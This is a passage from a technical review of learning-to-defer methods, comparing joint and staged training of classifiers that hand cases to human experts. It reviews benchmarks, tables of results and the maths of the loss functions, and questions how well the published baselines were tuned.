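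The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss, which is the error rate plus a penalty for consulting people. The range covers different values of that penalty.

| Task and network | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies, two layers of 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Slides, one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Slides, two layers of 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
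| Slides, two layers of 50 units | 0.0% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

These are relative reductions. If the staged system had a total loss of 0.10, a 9% reduction would lower it to 0.091. The gains shrank as the networks grew, as the theory predicts for classifiers with more capacity. They tended to be larger when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. This change also put the joint version ahead by up to 10% in a simpler pair of systems that had previously tied.

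The slides also show how a jointly trained classifier adapts to the pathologists' errors. About 68% of those errors fell in a group that made up only 10% of the slides, or about 13 of 127. The staged classifier was wrong on 29% of this group and the joint one on none, a difference of roughly four slides. But the joint classifier made more mistakes on slides that the pathologists almost always read correctly, and the overall loss fell by only 2%.

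The joint systems had one advantage in tuning. Wilder and colleagues trained them with several weightings of errors against consultation costs and, for each cost, reported the version with the lowest total loss. They describe no similar choice for the staged systems. This could matter on the slides, where most differences between the main systems are small and some are not statistically significant, but it is unlikely to explain a 39% reduction on 4,000 test galaxies.

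### Baselines that ignored the expert's strengths

In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) repeatedly refit the classifier on the cases where it did well relative to the human, then learned the deferral rule in a final stage.

The first test used 72 synthetic points and a model too simple to fit the whole curve. The model alone had an average squared error of 0.0053. Staged training, which added the best possible deferral rule to that model, lowered the error to 0.0020. Retraining the model for its share of the points lowered it further, to 0.0009. Staged training achieved 75% of the total improvement, even in an example designed to show its limits. Pairing the retrained model with the original model's deferral rule gave an error of 0.0031, worse than the 0.0020 from staged training.

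Okati and colleagues then used the hate-speech tweets and 10,000 galaxy images. They compared their method with four others:

- "score-based triage", an own-confidence threshold that always uses up the full deferral limit;
- "confidence-based triage", which trains the classifier on selected cases but assumes that people are equally accurate on all of them;
- Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss;
- "full automation triage", an ordinary classifier with a deferral rule learned afterwards.

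They credited the own-confidence threshold to Raghu and colleagues, whose main method also estimated human error for each case, but the version in this experiment left that estimate out. The best test of joint training here is therefore the comparison with full automation triage, which learns from both the classifier's and the human's errors.

Okati and colleagues' new method had the lowest error on both datasets, with deferral limits of 80% for tweets and 60% for galaxies. They published the errors only as curves, without a table of margins. They chose learning rates by cross-validation for every method except Mozannar and Sontag's, for which they used the published training procedure. They don't describe calibrating any of the baselines.

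The high deferral limits partly reflect how the data was built. The correct label was the annotators' most common answer, and the simulated human's answer came from the same annotators, so the simulated human could not be wrong about a tweet when all its annotators agreed.

Verma and Nalisnick reused this set-up, including its two confidence baselines, to test their one-vs-all loss. They added HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven categories. The expert was a second network that also saw details such as the patient's age and was 74% accurate. Over six training runs, the one-vs-all model performed best on tweets and galaxies and about as well as the other methods on skin lesions. These results also appear only as curves.

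The lead over the confidence baselines is weak evidence that joint training helps in this case, because the one-vs-all loss works much like a comparison rule. Neither confidence baseline estimated the expert's accuracy case by case, so the gain could come entirely from adding that estimate. Verma and Nalisnick also fixed α at 1 for Mozannar and Sontag's loss, although tuning it had improved the original results. They did so because they mainly wanted to compare the calibration of consistent losses.

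### When training for the team made results worse

The assumption that people are equally accurate on every case comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). The paper studied a person who accepts the classifier's answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise solves the case alone. A correct accepted answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and a case the person solved correctly earned 0.5 because solving it took effort. With these payoffs, the best confidence threshold for a person who never makes mistakes is 75%.

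Bansal and colleagues kept this rule fixed and compared a classifier trained in the ordinary way with one trained to maximise the team's expected payoff. They tuned both by cross-validation and averaged the results over 50 splits of the data. They made eight comparisons, using two types of model on each of four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital.

The team's actual payoff fell in all eight comparisons, by between 0.019 and 0.075. On one credit dataset and the reoffending data, it fell to exactly 0.5 for both types of model, the same as if the person had solved every case alone. The expected payoff, which the training was meant to raise, rose in six of the eight comparisons. It takes into account the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, whereas the actual payoff depends only on whether an accepted answer is right.

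Poor optimisation was not the whole explanation. Bansal and colleagues cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. On all four real datasets, maximising expected payoff still lowered the actual payoff, and searching for the highest actual payoff instead gained at most 0.007.

### Where the gains were large

The largest gains came with weak classifiers: linear models on synthetic data, a one-layer network on galaxies, and a deep network trained on only 2,000 images. With larger networks and ample data, the lead on photographs was about a point. There was little or no lead on tweets, on tissue slides with the largest network, or with simulated experts who knew either very few categories or all of them.

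This pattern fits the theory that joint training helps most when the classifier has little capacity, but poor calibration could produce a similar pattern. A network trained on a few thousand images is both less accurate and more overconfident, and both problems weaken an uncalibrated comparison rule. The one-layer network on galaxies is better evidence for the theory, because joint training cut the loss by 39% against a calibrated baseline. The one-point leads on photographs were not measured against a calibrated baseline, and the low deferral rates on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10H suggest that a tuned offset would have closed at least part of the gap.

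## What do side-by-side benchmarks find?

The early papers used different datasets, networks and baselines, so their reported gains are hard to compare. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods directly. They used the same learning rate and number of training epochs for every method on a given dataset, and repeated each run on five random splits. On the tasks with human answers, a tuned threshold on the model's own confidence did as well on average as their new joint loss, and better than the joint losses from 2020 and 2022.

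### Nine tasks with human answers

The benchmark has seven families of data. Two use simulated experts: synthetic points for linear models, and CIFAR-10 with experts who know only some categories. The other five use answers from people. They are CIFAR-10H, the hate-speech tweets, the COMPASS data on reoffending, ImageNet-16H and a set of chest X-rays. ImageNet-16H has 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, with human labels at four levels of image noise. The X-ray set has about 4,000 images, with readings for four conditions.

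For the tweets and X-rays, the expert is again one of the annotators whose labels determined the consensus, so the expert appears somewhat more accurate than an independent expert would.

The table compares the new joint loss with the two simple rules. The last column gives the joint loss's lead, in points, over whichever rule did better.

| Task | New joint loss | Own-confidence threshold | Comparison rule | Lead |
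|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 67.0% | 67.8% | 67.7% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 0.1 |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.1% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2% | 91.0% | 90.8% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5% | 87.5% | 86.8% | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 79.2% | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5% | 75.6% | 74.3% | −0.1 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.8% | −0.2 |
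| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 89.9% | 90.5% | 0.8 |

The threshold averaged 86.6% over the nine tasks, compared with 86.5% for the new joint loss, 86.2% for the comparison rule, 86.1% for the one-vs-all loss and 85.4% for the cross-entropy loss from 2020. The cross-entropy loss scored below the threshold on eight of the nine tasks, by as much as 4.9 points on the noisiest photographs.

The table omits two X-ray conditions on which no method beat the human alone. On both, the new joint method deferred to the human.

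Most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. Mozannar and colleagues kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. For ImageNet-16H, that is about 240 photographs per split, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points on one split at 80% accuracy. On COMPASS, a difference of 0.8 points amounts to fewer than two defendants per split. The published accuracies have no error ranges, and the five splits overlap, so averaging over them removes only part of the noise. Still, if joint training typically gained several points on tasks like these, the gain would be visible in these results.

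CIFAR-10H allows a direct comparison with the earlier experiments. In 2020, the cross-entropy loss scored 96.3% there, 1.2 points above the comparison rule's 95.1%. In the 2023 benchmark, the loss scored about the same, 96.0%, but the comparison rule rose to 96.8%. The two papers used different networks and training data, so it is unclear why the rule improved. The 2020 lead nevertheless depended on a comparison rule that could be improved by 1.7 points.

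### How were the simple rules tuned?

Mozannar and colleagues used validation data for every method, to choose the training epoch with the highest system accuracy. Some methods also received further tuning:

- for the new joint loss, a search over its weight α and a deferral threshold;
- for the cross-entropy loss, a choice among four values of α;
- for the own-confidence threshold, a cut-off chosen for the highest system accuracy.

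They describe no calibration or offset for the comparison rule. This may be why the threshold beat it on six of the nine human tasks, even though a rule with good estimates of the expert should do at least as well as one that ignores the expert. They advise practitioners to try the comparison rule first because it often beats the threshold, but it did so on only five of the twelve tasks in their results.

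The simulated CIFAR-10 experts show that an untuned comparison rule can fail badly. With an expert who knew five of the ten categories, the new joint loss scored 79.5%, the threshold 74.7% and the comparison rule 62.1%. The expert's skill depends only on the category, so a second model should be able to predict it fairly well. A paper that used the comparison rule as its only baseline would report a lead of 17.4 points, but the lead over the threshold is 4.8. The older joint losses came within a point of the new one.

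The search over α also helps explain why the new joint loss and the threshold perform so similarly on human data. With a small α, the new method behaves much like a threshold on the classifier's own confidence, and with a larger α, the classifier adapts more to the human. If adapting doesn't help, the search can select a small α using validation data.

On photographs with simulated experts, the new loss did beat the second-best method, by 0.8 points on average across the ten experts and by 2.8 points at most. The classifier was a small three-layer network, so this result fits the earlier finding that joint training helps most when the classifier is weak.

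### Linear models with a perfect solution

The largest leads came from synthetic data that Mozannar and colleagues built to have a perfect joint solution. They divided a 30-dimensional space with two random flat boundaries. On one side of the first boundary, the expert is always right, but the labels are random, so no classifier can learn to predict them. The second boundary separates the two labels among the remaining cases.

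The new joint loss scored 97.9% on this kind of data, compared with 91.8% for the comparison rule and 88.2% for the threshold. Mozannar and colleagues write that only their two new methods, this loss and an exact solver, came close to zero error, but in their results table the mixture-of-experts loss from 2017 scored 99.2%. That result agrees with the theory, because the 2017 loss is also realizable-consistent. It did poorly almost everywhere else, scoring 55.0% on the simulated CIFAR-10 task, the same as the expert would alone.

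On noisier data, where no perfect solution existed, the lowest possible error was 7.5%. With 1,000 points, the exact solver reached an error of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best older method 21.4%. The solver therefore improved on the new loss by 6.6 percentage points, while the new loss improved on the best older method by 3.6. Joint training could have done much better here than it did using gradient descent on any of the losses.

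### Retraining against moving a threshold

A clinic may want to defer 10% of its images this month and 20% next month. If it has a score for each image, it only needs to move the cut-off, as Soen and colleagues did to draw their curves. If it trained its model with a joint loss that includes a penalty for deferring, it usually has to retrain the model to change that penalty.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared the two approaches on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which show glaucoma. All methods used the same type of network. One learned method trained a network with an extra "defer" output, using a loss from the 2024 family of losses by Mao and colleagues. The other passed an ensemble's predictions to a small second network, which was trained to predict or defer using a version of the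 2020 cross-entropy loss.

The five other methods deferred the images with the highest uncertainty. The simplest measured how close the network's probability was to one half, which amounts to an own-confidence threshold. The rest made ten predictions per image and used their variance:

- an ensemble made them with ten separately trained networks;
- Monte Carlo dropout switched off random parts of one network;
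- a Bayesian network drew its weights at random from a learned distribution;
- SWAG recorded how the weights moved during training, fitted a bell curve to them and drew ten networks from it.

Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten versions of each learned method with different deferral costs. Small changes in the cost caused large changes in the deferral rate, and they found it very difficult to get any version to defer a large share of images. Accuracy on the remaining images rose at first as the methods deferred more, but started to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one method and 40% for the other. Accuracy kept rising for SWAG, the Bayesian network and the plain confidence score. SWAG looked the most promising overall. Monte Carlo dropout did badly, with accuracy falling steadily as it deferred more.

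Adjusting the threshold had problems too, because most uncertainty values were close to zero and a small change could send many images to the doctor at once. Wundram and Baumgartner tried 200 evenly spaced thresholds. Sorting the images by uncertainty would have given finer control wherever scores were not tied, but a clinic that handles images one at a time still has to set a threshold in advance from validation data.

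The mathematics of the second learned method suggests why the cost was so sensitive. As printed, its loss for one image is

−log p_y − β log p_defer,

where p_y is the probability of the correct label and β sets the deferral rate. As with the 2020 loss, the best outputs are proportional to the weights on the logarithms, so the system defers when

max_k P(y = k | x) ≤ β.

This is a threshold on the model's own confidence, with a cut-off of β. With perfect training, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 has the same effect as raising a confidence threshold from 90% to 95%. In practice, each new β requires another training run, which adds randomness, and if most images have a confidence near 100%, a tiny change in β changes whether many of them are deferred.

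### What the eye study measured

The formula also shows the study's main limit as a test of joint training. Neither learned loss has a term for whether the human would be right. Both reward deferral on every image as if the doctor were always right, and the dataset supplied no doctors' decisions for deferred images. The learned methods therefore could not adapt to a human's strengths, so Wundram and Baumgartner were comparing two ways of finding the classifier's likely errors.

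They scored each method by balanced accuracy on the images it kept, with healthy and glaucoma images counting equally. This can make useful deferral look harmful. Suppose a test set has 300 glaucoma images and the classifier catches 150. A rule defers 120 that the classifier would have caught and 80 that it would have missed. Accuracy on glaucoma images falls from 50% on all 300 to 30% on the 100 it keeps. But if the doctor catches 90% of the deferred cases, the classifier and doctor together miss 90 cases, compared with 150 for the classifier alone.

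The second learned method sent mostly glaucoma images to the doctor. Wundram and Baumgartner call this an unwanted shortcut because the method deferred those images whether or not the classifier would get them right. But without deferral, the classifier caught only 44% of glaucoma cases, so a clinic might well want a doctor to see them.

The classifiers also differed before any deferral. Balanced accuracy was 76.6% for SWAG and 74.6% for the first learned method, but AU-ROC was nearly the same (0.838 and 0.836), so part of the difference in balanced accuracy came from using a fixed cut-off of one half to diagnose glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner also used different criteria to select the models. They chose the uncertainty models by how well they detected glaucoma at high specificity, and the learned models by their lowest validation loss.

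The evidence against retraining is stronger than the evidence for how the methods rank. Choosing a deferral rate was hard with both learned losses, and the difficulty does not depend on how good the doctors are. It may be milder for joint methods whose threshold can be changed after training, as it can with the 2023 loss.

### Noise, blur and a different camera

Wundram and Baumgartner expected learned deferral to cope worse with unfamiliar images, because it learns from patterns specific to the training data. To test this, they added five levels of noise or blur to the test photographs. Blur made little difference for most methods. With noise, the second learned method became less accurate on the images it kept at every deferral rate, so it was mainly deferring images it would have classified correctly. Changing the first learned method's cost setting sometimes moved the deferral rate in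 the wrong direction.

Of the uncertainty methods, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected on noisy images. The Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so small that setting a threshold would be impractical. The plain confidence score, which most papers use as their baseline, did not behave as expected. A simple threshold rule may therefore need a better score than one network's softmax when the data shift.

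Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a different camera, but no classifier reached acceptable accuracy on them, so they did not compare deferral methods there. Their evidence about shifted data therefore comes from artificially degraded images from one collection. It also does not account for how well doctors read such images. Doctors may read noisy photographs less well too, in which case the most uncertain images are not always the best ones to defer.

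### Fraud alerts with nine analysts

Alves and colleagues compared two ways of estimating which analyst will be right about a fraud alert. The alerts came from a public set of one million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these among one classifier and nine simulated analysts, each taking about a tenth. The training data had about 2,900 decisions from each analyst.

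The proposed system uses a single model for all the analysts and a solver that assigns a whole batch of alerts together. The baseline, from a 2023 paper by Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, is a one-vs-all method for several experts. It has a separate model for each analyst and gives each alert to the best analyst whose quota isn't full.

The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1. The first two columns give the share of legitimate applications that the alert model flags and the cost of wrongly rejecting one.

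| Flagged | Cost of false alarm | Random assignment | One-vs-all | Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The new system cost 6% to 15% less than one-vs-all. It won significantly more often in five of the six scenarios, each with 25 variations of training data and workload. In three scenarios, one-vs-all did no better than assigning alerts at random.

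Alves and colleagues gave both systems the same separately trained classifier, and the one-vs-all loss lets every part train on its own, as in the version for one expert. The experiment therefore compares two staged systems rather than staged training with a joint loss, and it doesn't test a classifier that adapts to its analysts. It also doesn't include a threshold on the classifier's own confidence, so it remains unclear how much, if at all, estimating the analysts' skill helps.

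Better calibration does not account for the whole difference either. In the scenarios with the highest cost of a false alarm, the one-vs-all method had better-calibrated estimates of analysts' accuracy, yet its errors cost more. The new system's estimates usually ranked cases slightly better, and its solver could save strong analysts for the alerts where they would help most. The published comparison doesn't separate these two effects, though Alves and colleagues could have done so by running the solver on the one-vs-all estimates.

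When the penalty for false alarms was lowest, both systems did no better than chance at ranking cases by how likely analysts were to get them right.

### A rule with no training

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, tested a still simpler staged rule against learned methods for deferring to several experts. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The classifier answers if the set has one label, and if it has several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. If a skin lesion could be a mole or a melanoma, for example, the rule scores each expert on past cases where both the correct label and the expert's answer were one of those two, and picks the expert who was right most often.

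The rule needs past answers from each expert but no training by gradient descent. Bary and colleagues used validation data to choose the probability for the sets. The table shows system accuracy on HAM10000 skin-lesion images with nine simulated experts, the best of whom was right on 80.6%. The learned method is again from the 2023 paper by Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick. Bary and colleagues trained it both from random weights and from an already trained classifier.

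| Network | Classifier alone | Learned, from random weights | Learned, from trained classifier | Training-free rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 84.5% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| VGG-11 | 81.7% | 84.4% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.9% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The training-free rule leads the learned method by 4.3 to 5.6 points when the learned method starts from random weights, but the two are nearly level when it starts from a trained classifier. Much of that improvement probably came from longer training, because 50 more epochs raised the accuracy of the learned method's own classifier by 3.8 to 4.9 points over the one that the training-free rule used. Even with the better classifier, the learned method did not clearly beat the rule. However, it deferred only 7% to 15% of images, compared with 32% to 39% for the rule, so a clinic with little expert time might prefer it.

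On CIFAR-10H, the same learned method scored 99.5% to 99.6% and the training-free rule 99.2% to 99.5%. The learned method deferred almost every image, and its classifier contributed nothing. It beat the best single person, who was right on 98.95% of images, by choosing well among people. The training-free rule deferred 49% to 64% of images. With accuracy this high and no penalty for deferring, the task is a weak test of how well a method divides work between a classifier and a person.

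To gain its small lead, the learned method also used 50,000 human answers per expert, while the training-free rule used 1,500. Bary and colleagues tested the learned method with fewer answers and estimated that it needed 11,000 to 18,000 to beat the rule reliably when starting from a trained classifier, and 17,000 to 26,000 when starting from random weights.

The training-free rule assumes that an expert is equally good at all images in a given category. These tests suit it in that respect, because Bary and colleagues generated the training answers for CIFAR-10H from people's typical confusions between categories. A learned rule that takes the image as input could have an advantage when the assumption fails, as it would for a radiologist who struggles with blurred films of every kind.

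### Experts who join after training

A joint model learns the strengths of particular experts, so it can defer the wrong cases when the radiologist changes. Alves and colleagues see this as a reason to avoid joint training in practice. The joint model's classifier is also weakest on the cases it is trained to defer, which it must classify itself if the expert is away. In a staged system, the hospital can keep the classifier and replace only the estimate of the expert.

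Some recent methods try to learn a deferral rule that works for experts not seen in training, given a few examples of their answers. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), the system builds a statistical profile of the new expert from those examples. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) turn the examples into a compact description of the expert, which they use to generate artificial answers for training. On three datasets, models trained on these answers soon came close to the ideal reference system.

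The new expert may still differ too much from the people in the training data. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, a 2026 conference paper, traces this failure to networks that receive each category's information in a fixed position. Such a network can learn a shortcut such as "experts are good at category 3", which fails when a new expert is good at category 7. The paper hides which category is which by giving the deferral rule only structural facts, such as the classifier's confidence in its top label and the expert's estimated skill at that label. This improved results for new experts on medical images and on ImageNet-16H with real annotators, especially when the new experts were unlike the old ones.

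Those two inputs are almost the same as the numbers the comparison rule uses. The second is hard for a hospital to estimate from few answers. If a new radiologist has read 50 films and is right about 85% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is five percentage points. If those films are split evenly among five types, the standard error for each type is about eleven points, which is too large to show on which types the radiologist is better than a classifier of similar accuracy.

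## Why can joint training make the classifier worse?

Joint training can make the classifier worse even on films it has to classify itself, although it should let the classifier neglect only the films that the expert handles well. Researchers call this underfitting, meaning that the classifier fails to learn patterns that the same network would learn from the same data under ordinary training. Underfitting may be one reason why models trained with the 2020 cross-entropy loss scored below a tuned confidence threshold on eight of the nine human tasks in the 2023 benchmark. Underfitting gets worse when the system is penalized for each deferral or has several experts.

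### How deferral competes with the labels

In the cross-entropy loss, "defer" is one more label, so it shares the same 100% of probability with the real labels. Each training step moves the score of every output by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss, called the gradient. Let R be 1 if the expert read the film correctly and 0 otherwise. The upward push on each score is then

- correct label: 1 − (1 + R) × p_y
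- wrong label k: −(1 + R) × p_k
- defer: R − (1 + R) × p_defer.

In the earlier example, the film shows pneumonia and the network gives 50% to "pneumonia", 20% to "no pneumonia" and 30% to "defer". If the radiologist missed the pneumonia, the push is +0.5 on the correct label and −0.2 on the wrong one, so the gap between their scores widens by 0.7 units. If the radiologist was right, the pushes are 0 and −0.4, so the gap widens by only 0.4. The classifier therefore learns about 57% as much from the film when the radiologist read it correctly.

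This does no harm on films that the system will defer, but the classifier also has to learn from the many easy films that both it and the radiologist can read.

With several experts, the loss adds a deferral term for each one who was right, so the factor 1 + R becomes one plus the number of correct experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* gives the example of a case that six of eight experts get right. The loss for that case has seven logarithmic terms and gives it seven times the weight it has in ordinary training. Only one of those terms concerns the label, and training stops raising the correct label's probability once it reaches one seventh, or 14%. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them instead of on the borderline cases, where the choice between classifier and expert matters most.

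*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on average, the best output for each label is its true probability divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. In the earlier example of a film with a 30% chance of pneumonia and one radiologist, the two labels got 38% and 16%, a gap of 22 points. With eight radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, they get 10% and 4.3%, a gap of less than six points. The order is still correct, so the loss is still consistent, but a network trained on limited data can more easily confuse labels whose outputs are so close.

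### When each deferral has a price

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), found underfitting with a single expert when each deferral costs a fixed amount c. Including this cost in the cross-entropy loss adds a term that gives every label some credit, whether or not it is correct. When the expert is wrong, the best output for label k becomes

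(P(y = k | x) + c) / (1 + Kc),

where K is the number of labels. With 100 labels and c = 0.1, a label that is certain to be correct gets only 10%, and each wrong label gets about 1%. With two labels, the figures are 92% and 8%, so a pneumonia classifier would suffer much less. The original 2020 loss avoids the extra credit on cases the expert gets right, but not on cases the expert gets wrong, which are the ones where the system most needs its classifier.

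Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two fixes, each with two stages. In the first, they train without the deferral cost c, then defer when the expert's estimated accuracy exceeds the classifier's confidence by more than c. This is the comparison rule with an offset of c, except that both estimates come from one shared network. In the second, they freeze the jointly trained classifier and retrain only the deferral output with the cost included.

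Narasimhan and colleagues tested both repairs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a small network as the classifier and a larger specialist network as the expert. Their results, reported as curves, show that the repairs beat the cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses at most deferral rates, especially low ones. When the penalty for deferring was high, models trained jointly with those two losses did much worse than an ordinary classifier that never defers.

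Their only confidence baseline was a threshold on the classifier's own confidence. It did badly when the system sent many cases to a specialist, but with an expert trained on all categories, the repairs only matched it or did slightly better. They did not test a separately trained comparison rule, on the grounds that Mozannar and Sontag, and then Verma and Nalisnick, had already beaten Raghu and colleagues' confidence approach. Those results only weakly justify leaving it out, because the baselines on photographs either were apparently untuned or did not account for the expert's strengths.

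In *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce underfitting while keeping joint training. Their loss gives the extra credit only to the label the network currently scores highest. They applied it to three joint losses, including the asymmetric softmax from *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023). The asymmetric softmax keeps the label probabilities separate from deferral, but its estimate of the expert's accuracy still depends on the label scores.

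The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with an expert who is right 94% of the time on half the categories and guesses on the rest. The figures are errors per 100 images plus the penalty for deferrals, so lower is better.

| Loss | c = 0.1, original | c = 0.1, repaired | c = 0.4, original | c = 0.4, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.2 | 20.6 | 35.3 | 24.4 |
| One-vs-all | 24.7 | 22.9 | 50.7 | 25.2 |
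| Asymmetric softmax | 22.1 | 21.7 | 35.1 | 23.4 |

The repair helped less on CIFAR-10, as the formula predicts for ten labels. With c = 0.4, it lowered the cross-entropy figure from 19.2 to 15.2 in one setup and from 28.0 to 26.3 in another.

The 2024 paper compares the repaired losses only with the original ones, not with a confidence threshold, a staged method or a classifier that never defers, which would avoid the cost altogether. Only one of the paper's 48 CIFAR-100 results beats the 20.7% error of Mozannar and Sontag's ordinary classifier, though the comparison is rough because the training details differ. The repair clearly reduces the damage from underfitting, but a user might still have done better by never deferring.

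### Crediting one expert at a time

In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues showed that underfitting also occurs without a deferral cost if there are several experts. Their repair, called PiCCE (for "pick the confident and correct expert"), credits only one expert per case. Among the experts who were right, it picks the one with the highest score:

−log p_y − log p_(highest-scoring correct expert).

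The loss now has at most two terms, however many experts there are. The label probabilities are then divided by one plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so the divisor is at most two. The two labels in the example above would therefore get at least 35% and 15%.

The table gives system error in per cent. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet experts are simulated specialists in a few kinds of animal or breeds of dog. MiceBone is a set of microscope images labelled by professional annotators.

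| Data | Experts | Cross-entropy | PiCCE, cross-entropy | One-vs-all | PiCCE, one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 21.1 | 18.1 | 22.9 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 66.6 | 42.3 |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 13.0 |

With the older losses, adding experts raised error on all three datasets, even though an ideal system could ignore any experts it didn't need. The one-vs-all loss did worst on ImageNet, although its outputs are separate yes-or-no predictions whose probabilities don't have to sum to one. But these outputs share the network's earlier layers, and training with 20 expert terms may have made those layers less useful for predicting the labels.

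Liu and colleagues again compared only joint losses, leaving out staged methods because those need additional training. Their tables also lack a classifier that never defers. On ImageNet, even PiCCE had an error of 41% to 42%, while an ordinary ImageNet classifier in Soen and colleagues' dog experiment had an error of about 32% without deferral. The two papers trained their networks differently, but the gap in error is large enough that PiCCE may not have improved on a plain classifier at all.

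### Separate outputs for labels and experts

Montreuil and colleagues point out that PiCCE credits only one expert at a time. If two experts are right, it raises the score of the one that already scores higher and lowers the other's, so a small initial lead can become permanent.

They showed this on synthetic data where 15% of cases are of a rare type. On those cases, a specialist is right 75% of the time, while a generalist and the best possible classifier are each right 60% of the time. When the specialist is right, the generalist usually is too. PiCCE never chose the specialist, and its system accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for both the one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax. Liu and colleagues' condition for consistency holds in this example, so the failure probably comes from training or from the simple linear models, not from the solution that minimizes the loss.

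Montreuil and colleagues' own loss trains an ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output u_j for whether expert j is right:

−log p_y − w × Σ_j log(u_j if expert j was right, 1 − u_j if not).

The system defers to the expert with the highest u_j when that value exceeds the highest label probability. Extra experts no longer change the gradient on the label scores. Training with the loss also matched the best result in the specialist test, 87.5%. Montreuil and colleagues proved that if w is at least 1/4, the system's excess error is at most 2√2 times the square root of its excess loss, however many experts there are.

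A shared network learns these outputs, which are the two estimates that the comparison rule uses. Narasimhan and colleagues had already combined a softmax for the labels with a yes-or-no output for one expert. As with the one-vs-all loss, the label term does not depend on whether any expert was right, so good results are better evidence that accurate probability estimates help than that adapting the classifier to the expert helps.

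### CIFAR-10 with up to 32 experts

The main test used CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts. The best expert was right on 70% of images, the next on 69%, and so on. Each expert was equally accurate on every kind of image. The last two columns show how accurate each classifier would be if it classified every image itself.

| Method | System, 8 experts | System, 16 | System, 32 | Classifier, 8 | Classifier, 32 |
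|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Plain classifier, never defers | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

A seventh method, a loss from *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, deferred every image and scored 70.3%.

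Only the system trained with the separate-output loss beat the plain classifier, by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Its classifier alone was no better than the plain one, so the gain came from deferral. With eight experts, the system deferred about 4% of images. The reported accuracies imply that its classifier would have been right on roughly 47% of those, compared with about 70% for the best expert.

The best expert is right 70% of the time on any image, so the optimal rule here is to defer whenever the classifier's own confidence is below 70%. Montreuil and colleagues did not test this rule. A calibrated threshold on the plain classifier would probably have deferred many of the same images and gained a similar amount. The only baseline without joint training in the paper's tables is the classifier that never defers. The lead may also be slightly too high, because Montreuil and colleagues measured accuracy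 on the same validation images they used to choose w and the best training epoch.

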